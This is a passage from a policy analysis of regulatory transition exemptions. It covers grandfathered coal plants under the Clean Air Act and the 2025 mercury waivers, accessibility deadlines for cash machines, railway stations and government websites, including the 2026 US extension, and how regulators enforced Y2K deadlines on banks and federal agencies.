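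In the published version of their study (2025), Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. Together, these figures imply a fall from 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those chances stayed constant, 44 of every 100 boilers would last another twenty years without the exemption, compared with 72 with it. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days.

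The 2022 working paper had smaller estimates of both effects but a far higher estimate of the damage:

| Effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of retiring | 1.5 percentage points (84 percent) | 2.4 percentage points (60 percent) |
| Extra operating hours a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Yearly damage from extra sulphur dioxide | Up to $65 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |

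The two percentages in the first row are relative to different yearly retirement rates. The 84 percent is a fall of 1.5 points from a rate of about 1.8 percent, and the 60 percent is a fall of 2.4 points from a rate of 4 percent.

The change in the damage figure is harder to understand, since longer lives and longer hours should mean more damage. In the published abstract, the researchers call the new figure conservative but do not explain the revision. They may have changed the value they placed on each ton of pollution. The $65 billion estimate was for 1998, and the working paper's estimate of extra emissions that year was about 1.5 million tons, which implies more than $40,000 of damage per ton. The researchers reached the $65 billion by applying the harm from one additional ton to all 1.5 million, which they warned would tend to overstate the total. The direction of the effects is therefore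 much more certain than their cost in dollars.

The estimates of survival and operating hours also have a weakness, because almost every exempt boiler is older than almost every regulated one and no statistical control can fully remove differences in technology. When the researchers limited the 2022 sample to boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, the effects were in the same direction but smaller.

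Regulation still affected old plants. The economists Clay and Jha studied the 1970 act's effects in areas that failed to meet air-quality standards and found that productivity fell only at plants built before 1963, the year of an earlier, barely enforced Clean Air Act. Utilities took that act as a sign that stricter rules were coming, and designed and located their later plants accordingly. This supports Kaplow's claim that investors respond to laws they expect. Clay and Jha also found that production moved away from older, less productive plants. This is compatible with the boiler study, which compares exempt boilers with similar regulated ones and also found that the exemption was worth less in areas with poor air quality.

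#### The modification trigger and investment

The modification trigger might also have kept old plants inefficient. Power companies warned that strict enforcement would discourage repairs and leave those plants burning more fuel than necessary. The National Coal Council called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units".

Bushnell and Wolfram tested this by studying how plants changed as the threat of enforcement grew in the late 1990s. They compared plants that might have to install a scrubber with plants that already had one. The trigger posed much less risk to the second group, which went through the same changes in the electricity industry. Capital spending fell more at the plants without scrubbers. There was little sign of a similar fall in their spending on operations and maintenance, and their fuel efficiency did not get worse relative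 to the plants with scrubbers.

The trigger therefore seems to have discouraged investment, as the companies said, without causing the efficiency loss they predicted. The study could have missed a slow decline, because a plant that puts off an overhaul may run well for several years. It also cannot show whether the cancelled projects were useful upgrades or the attempts to extend a plant's life that the trigger was meant to discourage.

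Its evidence on retirement is more tentative. Plants in tightly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, which is not what one would expect if the exemption kept them open. But they were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were tightly regulated too. Bushnell and Wolfram suggest that owners had less reason to keep an exempt plant if they could replace its output from a lightly regulated area nearby.

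### Whether the plants were hard to check

Regulators in the 1970s had a reasonable way to estimate how much sulphur dioxide old plants produced, which suggests that difficulty of auditing does not explain the plants' exemption. Nearly all the sulphur in coal is emitted as sulphur dioxide unless a scrubber removes it, so emissions depend mainly on how much coal a plant burns and how much sulphur the coal contains. Federal records of coal deliveries to power stations, including the sulphur content, go back to 1972.

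Measurement became much better in the 1990s. Section 412 of the act, which Congress added in 1990, required both old and new plants to install continuous emissions monitors. Plants in the first phase of a new trading scheme had to install them by November 1993, and the rest by January 1995. The monitors' public data begin in 1995 and record emissions and operation hourly.

The monitors did not end the exemption. In the 2022 working paper, exempt boilers ran about 1,000 hours a year more than similar regulated ones until around 2010, fifteen years after hourly data became available. After that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Bialek and colleagues link the change to cheaper natural gas and the announcement of new environmental rules, not to better measurement.

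But easy measurement did give Congress another way to reduce pollution from exempt plants, without repealing the exemption. Under the trading scheme, the Acid Rain Program, an owner needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide, whatever the age of the boiler. Enforcing this required reliable emissions figures for every plant. Permit prices peaked at $860 a ton, and many owners of exempt boilers found it worthwhile to burn cleaner coal or install a scrubber. The gap in emissions per hour between exempt and regulated boilers narrowed, although the exempt ones kept their legal advantage.

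Regulators did find it hard to check whether owners had triggered New Source Review. A monitor in a chimney can record a rise in emissions, but not whether a turbine repair was routine. To judge that, the EPA needed the companies' engineering and financial records, and a definition of "routine" that both sides accepted. It did not seek the records on a large scale until 1998, when some of the work was nearly twenty years old.

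Even a plant's legal status could be hard to establish. There was no complete federal list of the boilers subject to New Source Review, and the records of the EPA and the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, were inconsistent. For some boilers built around the cut-off date, Bialek and colleagues had to ask state environmental departments or the plants.

The difficulty of auditing therefore does not explain why the plants were exempted, but it helps explain how long the exemption lasted. Weak enforcement of the trigger let owners keep exemptions that they might otherwise have lost. But enforcement was weak for other reasons too. Bialek and colleagues note that it was strongest under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and the difficulty of classifying a boiler repair does not depend on who is president.

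Retrofit cost explains the original decision better, because scrubbers were expensive and Congress expected most old plants to close before long. It does not explain why owners could keep claiming the exemption while spending heavily on rebuilding. State ownership explains little, because the exemption covered both private and public plants. The estimated effects also became weaker when Bialek and colleagues added state-owned and municipal boilers, although they were less sure which of those boilers were exempt.

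### The 2025 exemptions from the mercury rules

In 2025 President Trump exempted about a third of the country's coal plants from part of the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, a separate set of rules that applies to both old and new plants. The EPA issued the standards in 2012. In 2024 it tightened the limits on mercury and other toxic metals and required plants to monitor their particulate emissions continuously.

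The first proclamation, in April 2025, covered 148 generating units at 68 plants, according to NRDC's *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation’s Dirtiest Coal Plants*. A second, in July, brought the total to 71 plants. The proclamations gave each plant two more years after the tighter limits were due to begin, so the first exemptions would run from July 2027 to July 2029.

The Clean Air Act allows such an exemption only if the technology to meet a standard is "not available" and the exemption serves national security interests. No president had used this power before, according to a court filing by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that opposes the exemptions. The exemptions also went beyond coal plants. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that more than 180 industrial facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico obtained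 relief from various air rules after requesting it by email, based on 3,000 pages of those emails.

The EPA had already studied whether the plants could comply, so lack of information cannot explain these exemptions. NRDC, an environmental group suing over the exemptions, reports in *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al.* that the EPA acknowledged in 2025 that all but one facility could meet the tighter limits on arsenic and other toxic metals with existing controls. Citing EPA records, opponents of the exemptions also say in a press release, *Coalition Sues Trump EPA Over Illegal Repeal of Mercury and Air Toxics*, that 93 percent of American coal capacity already met the 2024 standards or was on course to do so.

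The length of the exemptions also did not depend on what each plant needed. Every coal plant that asked received two years, the legal maximum, even if it had asked for less time or planned to retire units sooner. Many owners admitted in their requests that they already had the necessary technology, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, another of the groups suing. If the exemptions had been based on retrofit costs, their length would have varied with the equipment each plant lacked. The uniform two years fit the political explanation better, since the administration was trying to support the coal industry as a whole.

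The press release also links the exemptions to an 18 percent rise in national sulphur dioxide emissions and a 9 percent rise in mercury emissions. That link is doubtful because the limits that the president waived were not due to apply until 2027. Owners might have cancelled planned improvements, but plants might also have burned more coal.

On 20 February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2024 changes from which the plants had been exempt and returned every plant to the 2012 limits, which it continues to enforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Loosens Biden Mercury Emission Limits for Coal Plants* (2026). The temporary relief for 71 plants now extends to all coal plants and has no end date. The repeal also dropped the requirement to monitor particulates continuously, the trade magazine ENR reports. Regulators will therefore know less about these emissions than they would have under the 2024 rule,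 so the relief has also made the plants harder to audit.

The courts have not decided whether the exemptions were legal. Twelve environmental groups sued on 12 June 2025, but the judge paused the case that September because the EPA was planning the repeal. Once the repeal was final, the government argued that the case no longer had a purpose, according to Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026). The judge paused the case again on 20 March 2026, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* showed no ruling by late July.

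The exemptions could still matter because about two dozen health and environmental groups filed a separate lawsuit over the repeal on 30 March 2026 (Borst, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over power plant rollback*). If the court restores the 2024 limits, the exempt plants would again have two more years than the others to comply. A judge might then have to decide whether technology that many of those plants had already installed was "not available".

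## Cash machines, railway stations and government websites under accessibility law

Whether a coal plant had lost its exemption often depended on repair records that the EPA did not have. Cash machines and railway stations are much easier to check. An inspector can plug headphones into a cash machine to hear whether it speaks, and can see whether a station has a lift. Websites are harder to check than either, because software can find some of their faults but only people can find the rest. Yet European law gave websites much less time than cash machines, and American law gave them much less time than railway stations that needed major rebuilding. If difficulty of auditing lengthened exemptions, websites should have had the longest of the three.

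### Up to twenty years for a cash machine

Article 32 of the European Accessibility Act sets different rules for products, contracts and self-service terminals, which include cash machines, ticket machines and airport check-in machines.

| What already existed on 28 June 2025 | How long it may continue | Must the member state allow this? |
|---|---|---|
| Products a company was already using to provide a service | Until 28 June 2030 | Yes |
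| Service contracts | Until they expire, for at most five years | Yes |
| Self-service terminals | To the end of their economically useful life, for at most 20 years from entry into use | No, each state decides |

The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the example of a bank whose advisers show customers investments on tablets that some disabled people cannot use. If the bank was using those tablets before the cut-off date, it can keep using them until 2030. Contracts may continue only "without alteration", so changing one ends its exemption.

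The act is a directive, so each member state had to write it into national law, and could be stricter. Germany chose a limit of 15 years for terminals, so a machine that entered service there in June 2024 must comply or be taken out of service by June 2039. A country that allows the full 20 years could let the same machine run until 2044. A state could also decline to give terminals a special period. On a natural reading of Article 32, its terminals would then have until 2030, like other products.

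Disability organisations campaigned for shorter limits. In a campaign toolkit from the European Union of the Deaf, the European Disability Forum gives the deadline for existing terminals as an example of one that is "unreasonably long" and urges national groups to get it shortened. The toolkit puts the last possible date for an inaccessible terminal at 2045, 26 years after the EU adopted the act.

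The 20-year exemption is tied to a machine's useful life, which suggests that it exists to spare banks the cost of replacing equipment early. Some accessibility features, such as a lower screen, may require a new machine, and a bank that had to replace a three-year-old model would lose most of what it paid. Difficulty of auditing cannot explain the exemption, because a bank knows how many machines it owns and where they are, and an inspector can test the speech output, keys and screen height in a few minutes.

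That reasoning supports an exemption for the life of the machine, but not necessarily one of 20 years. The EUD toolkit defines economic life as the period for which a product is expected to remain useful to its owner. An inspector can check when a machine was installed, but has little means of disputing the owner's view that it is still useful. Because economic life is hard to audit, the rule has a fixed maximum to stop owners from extending the exemption indefinitely. A state that wants a tighter limit can choose a lower number, as Germany did.

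American banks had far less time to make their cash machines accessible. In September 2010 the US Justice Department adopted standards that required the machines to have speech output, and banks had to comply by March 2012. The requirement covered machines already in use, although banks could plead undue burden and did not have to lower machines that met an older height limit. American and European machines were much the same, so their technology cannot explain the difference between 18 months and 20 years. Part of the explanation is that the American rule treated speech output, which owners could often add to an existing machine, separately from height, which might require a new installation, whereas the European exemption covers the whole machine.

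The audit explanation fits the EU's treatment of websites even less well. A website takes longer to check than a cash machine, yet its owner got no extra time. Taylor Wessing warns that the 2030 date is not a general grace period. Online shops have had to make their websites and apps accessible since 28 June 2025, and breaches of the German law can bring fines of up to €100,000. Website owners did have six years' notice, and most companies rewrite parts of their websites every year anyway.

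An earlier EU directive on public bodies' websites did distinguish old from new. Sites published after 23 September 2018 had to comply by 23 September 2019, and older ones by 23 September 2020. Old websites therefore got one extra year, compared with up to 20 for old cash machines, which is roughly what one would expect if the length of an exemption depends on how long the exempted system stays in use.

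### Up to thirty years for a railway station

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which Congress passed in July 1990, required underground and light rail operators to make "key stations" accessible, but not to rebuild every existing station. Federal regulations define key stations mainly by how much passengers depend on them. They include stations with at least 15 percent more boardings than average, interchanges, many end stations, and stops that serve places such as hospitals, universities and government offices.

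Section 227 of the act gave operators three years, until July 1993, to make key stations accessible. The Secretary of Transportation could extend this to as much as 30 years for stations that needed "extraordinarily expensive structural changes" or replacement. The regulations give installing lifts and raising a whole platform as examples of such changes. Two-thirds of the stations with an extension had to be accessible within 20 years. Operators also had to hold a public hearing, consult disabled people and submit a plan with milestones.

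Commuter lines also had three years to make their key stations accessible, with extensions of up to 20 years where raising the platform was the only solution. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had 20 years to make all its stations accessible.

A single statute sets these periods, and an inspector could check every station the same way, by going there with a wheelchair. The deadline is three years or thirty depending on the cost of the building work. The stations are better evidence than the coal plants that retrofit cost explains long exemptions, because Congress made the longer period conditional on that cost instead of assuming that everything old would be expensive to retrofit.

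Passengers' dependence on stations may have contributed to the long exemptions. A city cannot close a busy interchange for years while it digs a lift shaft, and working around passengers makes construction slower and more expensive. But the stations people relied on most were the ones that had to comply, while quiet stations usually had no deadline.

New York's subway has 472 stations, and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs it, agreed with disability groups on a list of 100 key stations to make accessible by 2020. When the 30-year period ended in July 2020, only about a quarter of all stations were accessible. Almost four-fifths had never been on the list. For most passengers who could not use stairs, the exclusion of these stations was a bigger obstacle than the length of the extension.

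When an operator alters a station in a way that affects how people can use it, the ADA requires the altered part to be accessible to the maximum extent feasible, even if the station is not on the list. The Authority renovated Middletown Road station in the Bronx without adding a lift, and in March 2019 a federal judge ruled that it should have installed one, whatever the cost, if that was technically feasible. Anyone who uses a station can see the facts of such a renovation, unlike the facts in the dispute over "routine maintenance" at power stations, so a passenger group could bring the case without asking for the operator's engineering files.

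In 2022 the Authority settled lawsuits brought under New York City's human rights law and the ADA's rule on alterations. It agreed to make at least 95 percent of subway stations accessible by 2055, 65 years after the ADA became law. The work is expensive, and the Authority's capital plan for 2020 to 2024 set aside about $5.2 billion for 70 stations, or roughly $74 million each.

Many Amtrak stations were still inaccessible when the company's 20-year deadline passed in July 2010. The Justice Department did not reach a settlement with Amtrak until December 2020, and the settlement covered work on at least 135 stations over the following ten years. Amtrak thus benefited from a decade of tolerated non-compliance after its legal exemption ended. The violations were easy to detect, since passengers could see which platforms they couldn't reach.

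### Fourteen years of work on a website rule

Title II of the ADA forbids state and local governments from excluding disabled people from their services. In 1996 the Justice Department told a senator that this applied to services on the internet, but for decades the department set no technical standard. Blind people commonly use a screen reader, software that turns a web page into speech or braille one item at a time. If a city's parking page has an unlabelled button, the software may announce only that a button is there, so the user has to guess whether pressing it pays the fine or cancels the payment.

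The Department of Justice began writing an accessibility standard in July 2010. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) traces how the time the Department planned to give organizations to comply grew between 2010 and 2026.

| Year | Step | Time to comply after the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First notice, with about 400 comments | Six months to two years |
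| 2016 | Second notice, with about 200 comments | Two to three years |
| 2023 | Formal proposal, with about 345 comments | Two years for larger bodies, three for smaller ones |
| 2024 | Final rule | The same |
| 2026 | Extension | Three years for larger bodies, four for smaller ones |

Larger bodies are those serving at least 50,000 people. Smaller bodies also include special districts, which are local authorities with one or a few functions, such as water supply. Some commenters in 2016 wanted the rule to apply at once, while the city of Portland asked for ten years. In 2017, under the first Trump administration, the Department withdrew both notices and said it was considering whether it needed a specific standard. It resumed the work in 2023.

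The Department of Justice's final rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024), adopted version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, had published in June 2018. Websites and apps must meet the 50 criteria of the guidelines' middle level, AA. The Department estimated that compliance would cost public bodies less than 1 percent of their revenue on average, and that the benefits to society would exceed the costs by $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year.

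Government websites did not get a longer exemption than private ones. The Department also began work on a rule for private businesses in July 2010, but it never got past the first notice. Businesses therefore have no deadline for meeting WCAG, although customers can sue them under the ADA's general ban on discrimination. The National Federation of the Blind's *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule regarding ADA Title II* (2026) cites 3,117 such website lawsuits in federal courts in 2025.

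### The extension of April 2026

Larger bodies were due to comply by 24 April 2026 and smaller bodies by 26 April 2027. On 20 April 2026 the Department gave larger bodies until 26 April 2027 and smaller bodies until 26 April 2028. The change took effect immediately, and the Department invited comments only afterwards. Like the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI, this was a general delay rather than a transition exemption.

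The Department of Justice said it had overestimated what public bodies could do with their staff and technology. University associations had written that preparation was taking a lot of staff time. School associations asked for a delay or a lower standard, and one had surveyed 60 members, many of whom expected to hire people and to struggle with the cost. The Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses and small local governments, said that small governments lacked technical staff. In 2023 it had asked for bodies serving fewer than 50,000 people to get four or five years to comply, and the extension gives them four.

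The Department had also expected more from technology. It found that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so people must do more of the work. A congressman had told it that scientific and mathematical material was particularly difficult. For example, a screen reader cannot read an equation in a scanned lecture handout until someone converts it into text with the right structure, and a small error in the conversion can change the equation's meaning.

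Supporters of the original date had also written. A group of accessibility organisations told the White House budget office in July 2025 that even complex teaching software could be made accessible, especially if developers planned for it from the start. They argued that a delay would penalise the colleges that had done the work. The National Federation of the Blind wrote that the rule was already a compromise, reached after 14 years of consultation.

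The Department replied that something may be possible, but not by the deadline, and that a delay does not disadvantage bodies that already comply. It added that the 2024 compromise had underestimated the burden, and that years of consultation do not show whether a town can finish on time. The first and last replies are logically sound, but they do not establish how many bodies were actually behind, and the Department published no count. It relied on correspondence and its own observations, which it did not describe in detail.

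In its lawsuit over the extension, the National Federation of the Blind (2026) argues that little of the evidence was new. The letters from the universities and the Office of Advocacy date from May 2025, nearly a year before the extension. In their letter, the universities wrote that they were "preparing to comply" and did not say that they would miss the deadline. According to the Federation, the 2024 rule relied only on the fact that better tools existed than in 2010, not on any particular future technology. The disability lawyer's website LFLegal (2026) notes that the Department had publicly signalled in September 2025, well before the April extension, that it might revisit parts of the rule.

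This resembles the problem of a regulator who cannot see what compliance costs, because the bodies that wanted more time supplied most of the evidence that they needed it. The Department could have asked for progress reports, or given more time only to those that showed a need, as Congress did with railway stations. Instead it gave every body another year, including those that had finished. It had already analysed a timetable one year longer when it wrote the 2024 rule, and it cited that analysis to justify skipping a new round of comments. The Department's choice of one year therefore seems to reflect convenience and speed more than any estimate of how long the remaining work would take.

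Politics may also have contributed. The Department classed the extension as a deregulatory action under a presidential order that requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one. The National Federation of the Blind calls the extension an attempt to effectively repeal the policy without the full procedure. That is a plaintiff's view, but the Department did say it planned further rulemaking on the substance of the requirements, and it left open the possibility of more delays.

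#### Why the Department could not simply look away

The Department of Justice said it could not keep the deadline and choose not to enforce it, because Title II lets individuals sue. Once the deadline passed, a blind resident could have sued an unready county whatever the Department did, and recovered legal fees if the suit succeeded. Where people other than the regulator can enforce a rule, the regulator's tolerance gives operators little protection, so those who want relief need it written into the rule.

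Public bodies do not have to take any step that would fundamentally alter a service or impose an undue financial or administrative burden. The Department answered that a body must assess its resources and write down its reasons before using these defences, and that the time would be better spent fixing websites. The National Federation of the Blind replied that the delay would increase the legal risk. Residents can still sue under the general duty, and courts would have to decide those cases without the rule's clear standard and exceptions.

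#### What the delay saves

The Department estimated that the one-year delay would save public bodies $2.775 billion over ten years, in present value. It assumed that the work would cost $16.949 billion in the first year and $1.990 billion in each later year, and it discounted future costs at 7 percent a year. Under the old timetable, the $16.949 billion falls in year 1 and has a present value of $15.840 billion. Moving it to year 2 lowers that to $14.804 billion, a saving of about $1.04 billion.

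The remaining $1.74 billion is the present value of a year of routine accessibility work that no longer falls within the ten years. Nearly two-thirds of the saving therefore comes from doing less work rather than doing the same work more cheaply. The Department said it could not quantify how the delay would affect benefits. In its 2024 analysis, it had estimated that the longer timetable would bring net benefits of $1.3 billion a year, less than it estimated for the dates it originally chose.

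### What automated checks can detect

An automated checker loads a web page and can tell from its code whether a picture has a text description, a form field has a label and the page specifies its language. It can also measure contrast more precisely than a person can. WCAG defines the contrast between two colours as (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. White text on a grey of brightness 0.18 scores 4.57 and passes. On a grey of 0.19 it scores 4.38 and fails, though few people would notice the difference.

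Many other criteria depend on meaning. A checker can confirm that a photograph has a description, but it may accept a file name such as "IMG_2041", which is useless to a blind visitor. AI models can now describe most pictures well, which reduces this problem, but the right description also depends on why the picture is there. A photograph of the town hall may be decoration on a news page, but on a page of directions it may be the only thing that shows where the step-free entrance is.

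Automated checks also have trouble with tasks that run over several pages. Suppose a resident applies for a parking permit, makes a mistake and gets an error message in red. A checker that scans only the first page will miss the message. A person using a keyboard and a screen reader will soon find out whether the software reads it aloud and whether they can go back and correct the form. The trade site Accessibility.com, in *Title II Accessibility*, therefore advises public bodies to combine automated scans with manual checks and screen-reader tests.

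One unlabelled field on a permit form is therefore good evidence that the form breaches the standard, and it takes almost no effort to find, but a clean scan of the whole site does not prove that the site complies. Clym's *Many big-city websites still have accessibility barriers as 2027 deadline nears* (November 2026) reported that many American cities' websites still had problems. Clym sells compliance software and so gains from finding them. But outsiders can repeat this kind of check because the pages are public, unlike a power company's repair records.

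The Department did raise one objection about auditing. The 2024 rule links to the 2018 text of WCAG, which links to explanatory pages that the Consortium can change at any time. The Department argued that these pages alter the requirements, so public bodies cannot know what compliance means. If that were right, there would be no stable test to audit against. But as the National Federation of the Blind points out, the rule names the June 2018 version and states that later versions do not apply automatically. The Consortium also treats the explanatory pages as guidance, not as part of the standard. The pages might confuse a small town's web manager, but clearer instructions would address that more directly than another year to comply.

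The practical difficulty is fixing inaccessible material. In an hour, a scan might list 10,000 pictures that lack descriptions, but somebody then has to write the descriptions or check what an AI tool has written. The National Federation of the Blind says that cheap and simple tools have made this work easier than the 2024 rule assumed, while the Department says the tools have fallen short of its expectations, and neither cites measurements. They may both be right about different material, since describing a new picture takes much less time than converting decades of scanned physics handouts.

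The Department's other point about AI is weaker. Public bodies now use generative AI to produce large amounts of material, some of it inaccessible, and the Department counted this as a reason for delay. But a body that adds inaccessible pages faster than before will have more to repair in 2027 than in 2026.

### The old documents that stay exempt

The 2024 rule also contains true transition exemptions, with no end date. They cover PDFs, word-processor files and similar documents that a public body had already put online, and its old social media posts. Archived pages are exempt if the body keeps them only for reference or record-keeping and stores them in a marked area. They lose the exemption if the body changes them, much as a coal plant can lose its exemption after a major change to its boiler.

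Disability groups objected to the exemption for old documents. The Department kept it, but not for documents that people currently use to apply for a service or take part in one. A council can leave the minutes of a 2009 meeting as they are, but has to fix a 2009 form that residents still need for a building permit. The documents that people depend on most must therefore comply, and the rest are exempt because of the cost of converting them.

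The cut-off for exempting documents and posts is the day the public body has to start complying, so the extension moved it too. Suppose a county of 80,000 people posted an inaccessible report on its road repairs in September 2026. The report would have breached the rule under the original dates, but it is now permanently exempt unless residents need it to use a service. The one-year delay gives the same exemption to other documents posted during that year. The National Federation of the Blind similarly complains that the delay lets public bodies create even more inaccessible material. The Department accepted that some disabled people would have to request accessible versions of documents and wait for them.

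### The case over the new dates

The health department also postponed a similar rule for organisations it funds, such as hospitals and clinics. Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules* (2026) reports that the first deadline moved from May 2026 to May 2027, and that the department plans to use the year to reconsider the rule's substance.

The National Federation of the Blind sued both departments in a federal court in Maryland on 21 May 2026. It argues that they broke the law by changing the dates without first consulting the public, and that they did not properly consider the harm to disabled people. The Justice Department says it had no time to consult before the April deadline. Since the letters it relied on were almost a year old by then, the court may ask why the department did not start earlier.

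The dates have not changed again. In late July, the Justice Department's guidance page, *State and Local Governments* (2026), still listed the deadlines as April 2027 and April 2028. *Title II Accessibility* reported that the case was still pending on 10 November and that the Federation had asked the judge to decide it without a trial. If the judge restores the original dates, the deadline for larger bodies will already have passed, and residents will be able to sue those that waited to comply.

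## The year 2000 date problem, where the deadline could not be moved

The Justice Department postponed its website rule four days before the first deadline. American regulators could not postpone the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, because programs in banks and government offices would start producing errors on 1 January 2000 whatever deadline the law set. Many of these programs would have been obvious candidates for an extension, had one been possible, because they were old, complex and poorly documented, and millions of people depended on them.

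### A fault in two digits

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so 1985 became 85. Suppose a bank's program works out the age of a loan made in 1985. In 1999 it correctly calculates 99 − 85 = 14. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 85 = −85. The program might then stop, or it might drop the minus sign and charge 85 years of interest.

Programmers could easily correct one such calculation, but they struggled to find them all. Any line of code that subtracted, compared or sorted dates could fail, and a large organisation might have millions of lines of code. Some organisations had lost a program's source code, the version people can read, and had only the version the computer runs. Their programmers could not look up how the program handled dates, so they often had to replace the program.

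The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that many organisations documented their old systems for the first time while repairing them. Many also discovered that their inventories of computers and software were wrong or did not exist. In late 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had just identified 245 more critical systems that it had not yet assessed.

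Links between systems added to the work, because a repaired program could still fail if another program sent it dates in the old format. Federal agencies had 284 data exchanges with the states alone, for programmes such as unemployment insurance. In October 1997 the agencies and the states agreed to use four-digit years in these exchanges.

The fault was easier to audit in one respect, because an owner could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what happened. The US Navy demonstrated a successful drill of this kind to the Senate committee's staff during exercises at sea in 1999. Such a test could miss a rarely used part of a program, but everyone agreed on what a correct date was.

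### Milestones and ratings for banks

Bank supervisors could not move the final deadline, so they set earlier ones. They worked through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the federal regulators of banks, savings institutions and credit unions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, lists the main dates in its *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments* (1998). Banks needed written test plans by 30 June 1998. Those that did their own processing had to start testing their critical systems by 1 September and largely finish by the end of the year. Banks that relied on outside companies had until 31 March 1999 to largely finish testing with them. By 30 June 1999, banks had to finish all testing of critical systems and have most of the repaired systems in use.

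That left six months to deal with any problems found in testing. Hawke (1999), who supervised the national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress that the regulators had chosen the June date for this reason.

Examiners visited every insured institution and gave it one of three grades. A "Satisfactory" bank was roughly on schedule, with only minor weaknesses and directors who understood the risk. A "Needs Improvement" bank was behind schedule, or its managers did not fully know how the work was going. An "Unsatisfactory" bank had serious problems that were hard to correct. The grades therefore measured how well a bank was managing its repairs as much as whether its software worked, although the second round of examinations concentrated on test results.

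| Date | Institutions | Satisfactory | Needs Improvement | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998, FDIC-supervised only | 6,034 | 5,296 | 695 | 43 |
| March 1999, FDIC-supervised only | 5,867 | 5,709 | 144 | 14 |
| March 1999, all insured | 10,379 | 10,042 | 313 | 24 |
| June 1999, all insured | 10,335 | 10,246 | 78 | 11 |

Banks that fell behind faced penalties well before 2000. In November 1997 the Federal Reserve (1997) issued its first Year 2000 order, against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation, a small banking group in Georgia. Other regulators issued orders against the group's three banks, which had to install a new computer system, according to American Banker's *Year 2000*. The FDIC could also fine a bank, refuse its applications or lower its general rating, which could raise its deposit insurance premiums.

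Most banks received milder treatment. In *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector*, Tanoue (1999), who chaired the FDIC, told Congress that the agency had completed 552 corrective actions by March 1999. Of these, 379 were resolutions by a bank's own board and only 10 were cease-and-desist orders. By then, 488 of the 552 banks had reached a "Satisfactory" rating. Tanoue credited the actions for this improvement, though some of those banks would probably have caught up anyway.

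The supervisors did allow some leeway on the interim dates. About a quarter of national banks missed the March 1999 target for testing with outside companies. The regulators had asked for "substantially complete" testing without defining the phrase, and Hawke's office eventually took it to mean finishing within two weeks of the June deadline. A bank with many critical systems could also keep its "Satisfactory" grade if only an insignificant number were unfinished. Two extra weeks is very little compared with the 20 years European banks can get for old cash machines.

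Regulators held the largest banks to the June deadline, even though their systems were harder to check, and relied on teams of examiners stationed at the banks. Hawke reported that the share of national banks with over $1 billion in assets rated "Satisfactory" fell from 92 to 88 percent in early 1999, while 97 percent of the smallest banks had that grade. He attributed the fall to the complexity of large banks' operations and the scale of their testing. By the end of June, larger banks were more likely than small ones to be rated "Satisfactory", according to American Banker's *Feds Say 99% of Institutions Are Up to Speed on Y2K Switch*. The 11 "Unsatisfactory" institutions had average assets of $47 million.

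These audits took a lot of labour. In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted more than 22,000 financial institutions, service companies and software vendors that the regulators had to oversee with a limited number of examiners. GAO also criticised the FDIC because its examiners reported too little to show how ready each bank was. The regulators later told GAO that they had done few examinations of internet banking, partly because Year 2000 work had taken up their examiners' time.

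### Sorting government systems by importance

The federal government had too many systems to repair at once, so it started with those it called "mission-critical". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, supervised the work but let each agency decide which systems qualified. In November 1997 the 24 largest agencies listed 8,589 mission-critical systems, of which 27 percent were ready for 2000.

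OMB had asked agencies to have their repaired systems in use by November 1999, but it judged that this left too little room for delays and moved the target to March 1999. Because the final date could not move, slow progress was a reason to set an earlier target, so that agencies had time to test their repairs in daily use. The EU, by contrast, postponed its rules for high-risk AI when preparations ran late.

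By 31 March 1999, 92 percent of 6,123 mission-critical systems had met the target, according to Nextgov's *Y2K czar declares feds will be ready for 2000* (1999). Thirteen of the 24 agencies had finished. The other eleven appear in testimony by Dodaro (1999), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, on behalf of GAO:

| Agency | Mission-critical systems | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2,038 | 245 |
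| Transportation | 608 | 67 |
| Treasury | 322 | 29 |
| Health and Human Services | 287 | 25 |
| Justice | 220 | 19 |
| Agriculture | 350 | 15 |
| Energy | 420 | 12 |
| Commerce | 473 | 11 |
| State | 59 | 7 |
| Agency for International Development | 7 | 7 |
| NASA | 157 | 2 |

More than half of the unfinished systems were at the Defense Department. OMB was most worried about the health and transportation departments and the Agency for International Development. The transportation department's problem was mainly the FAA. The health department depended on private contractors to process claims for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, and in late 1997 it had little legal power to make them hurry.

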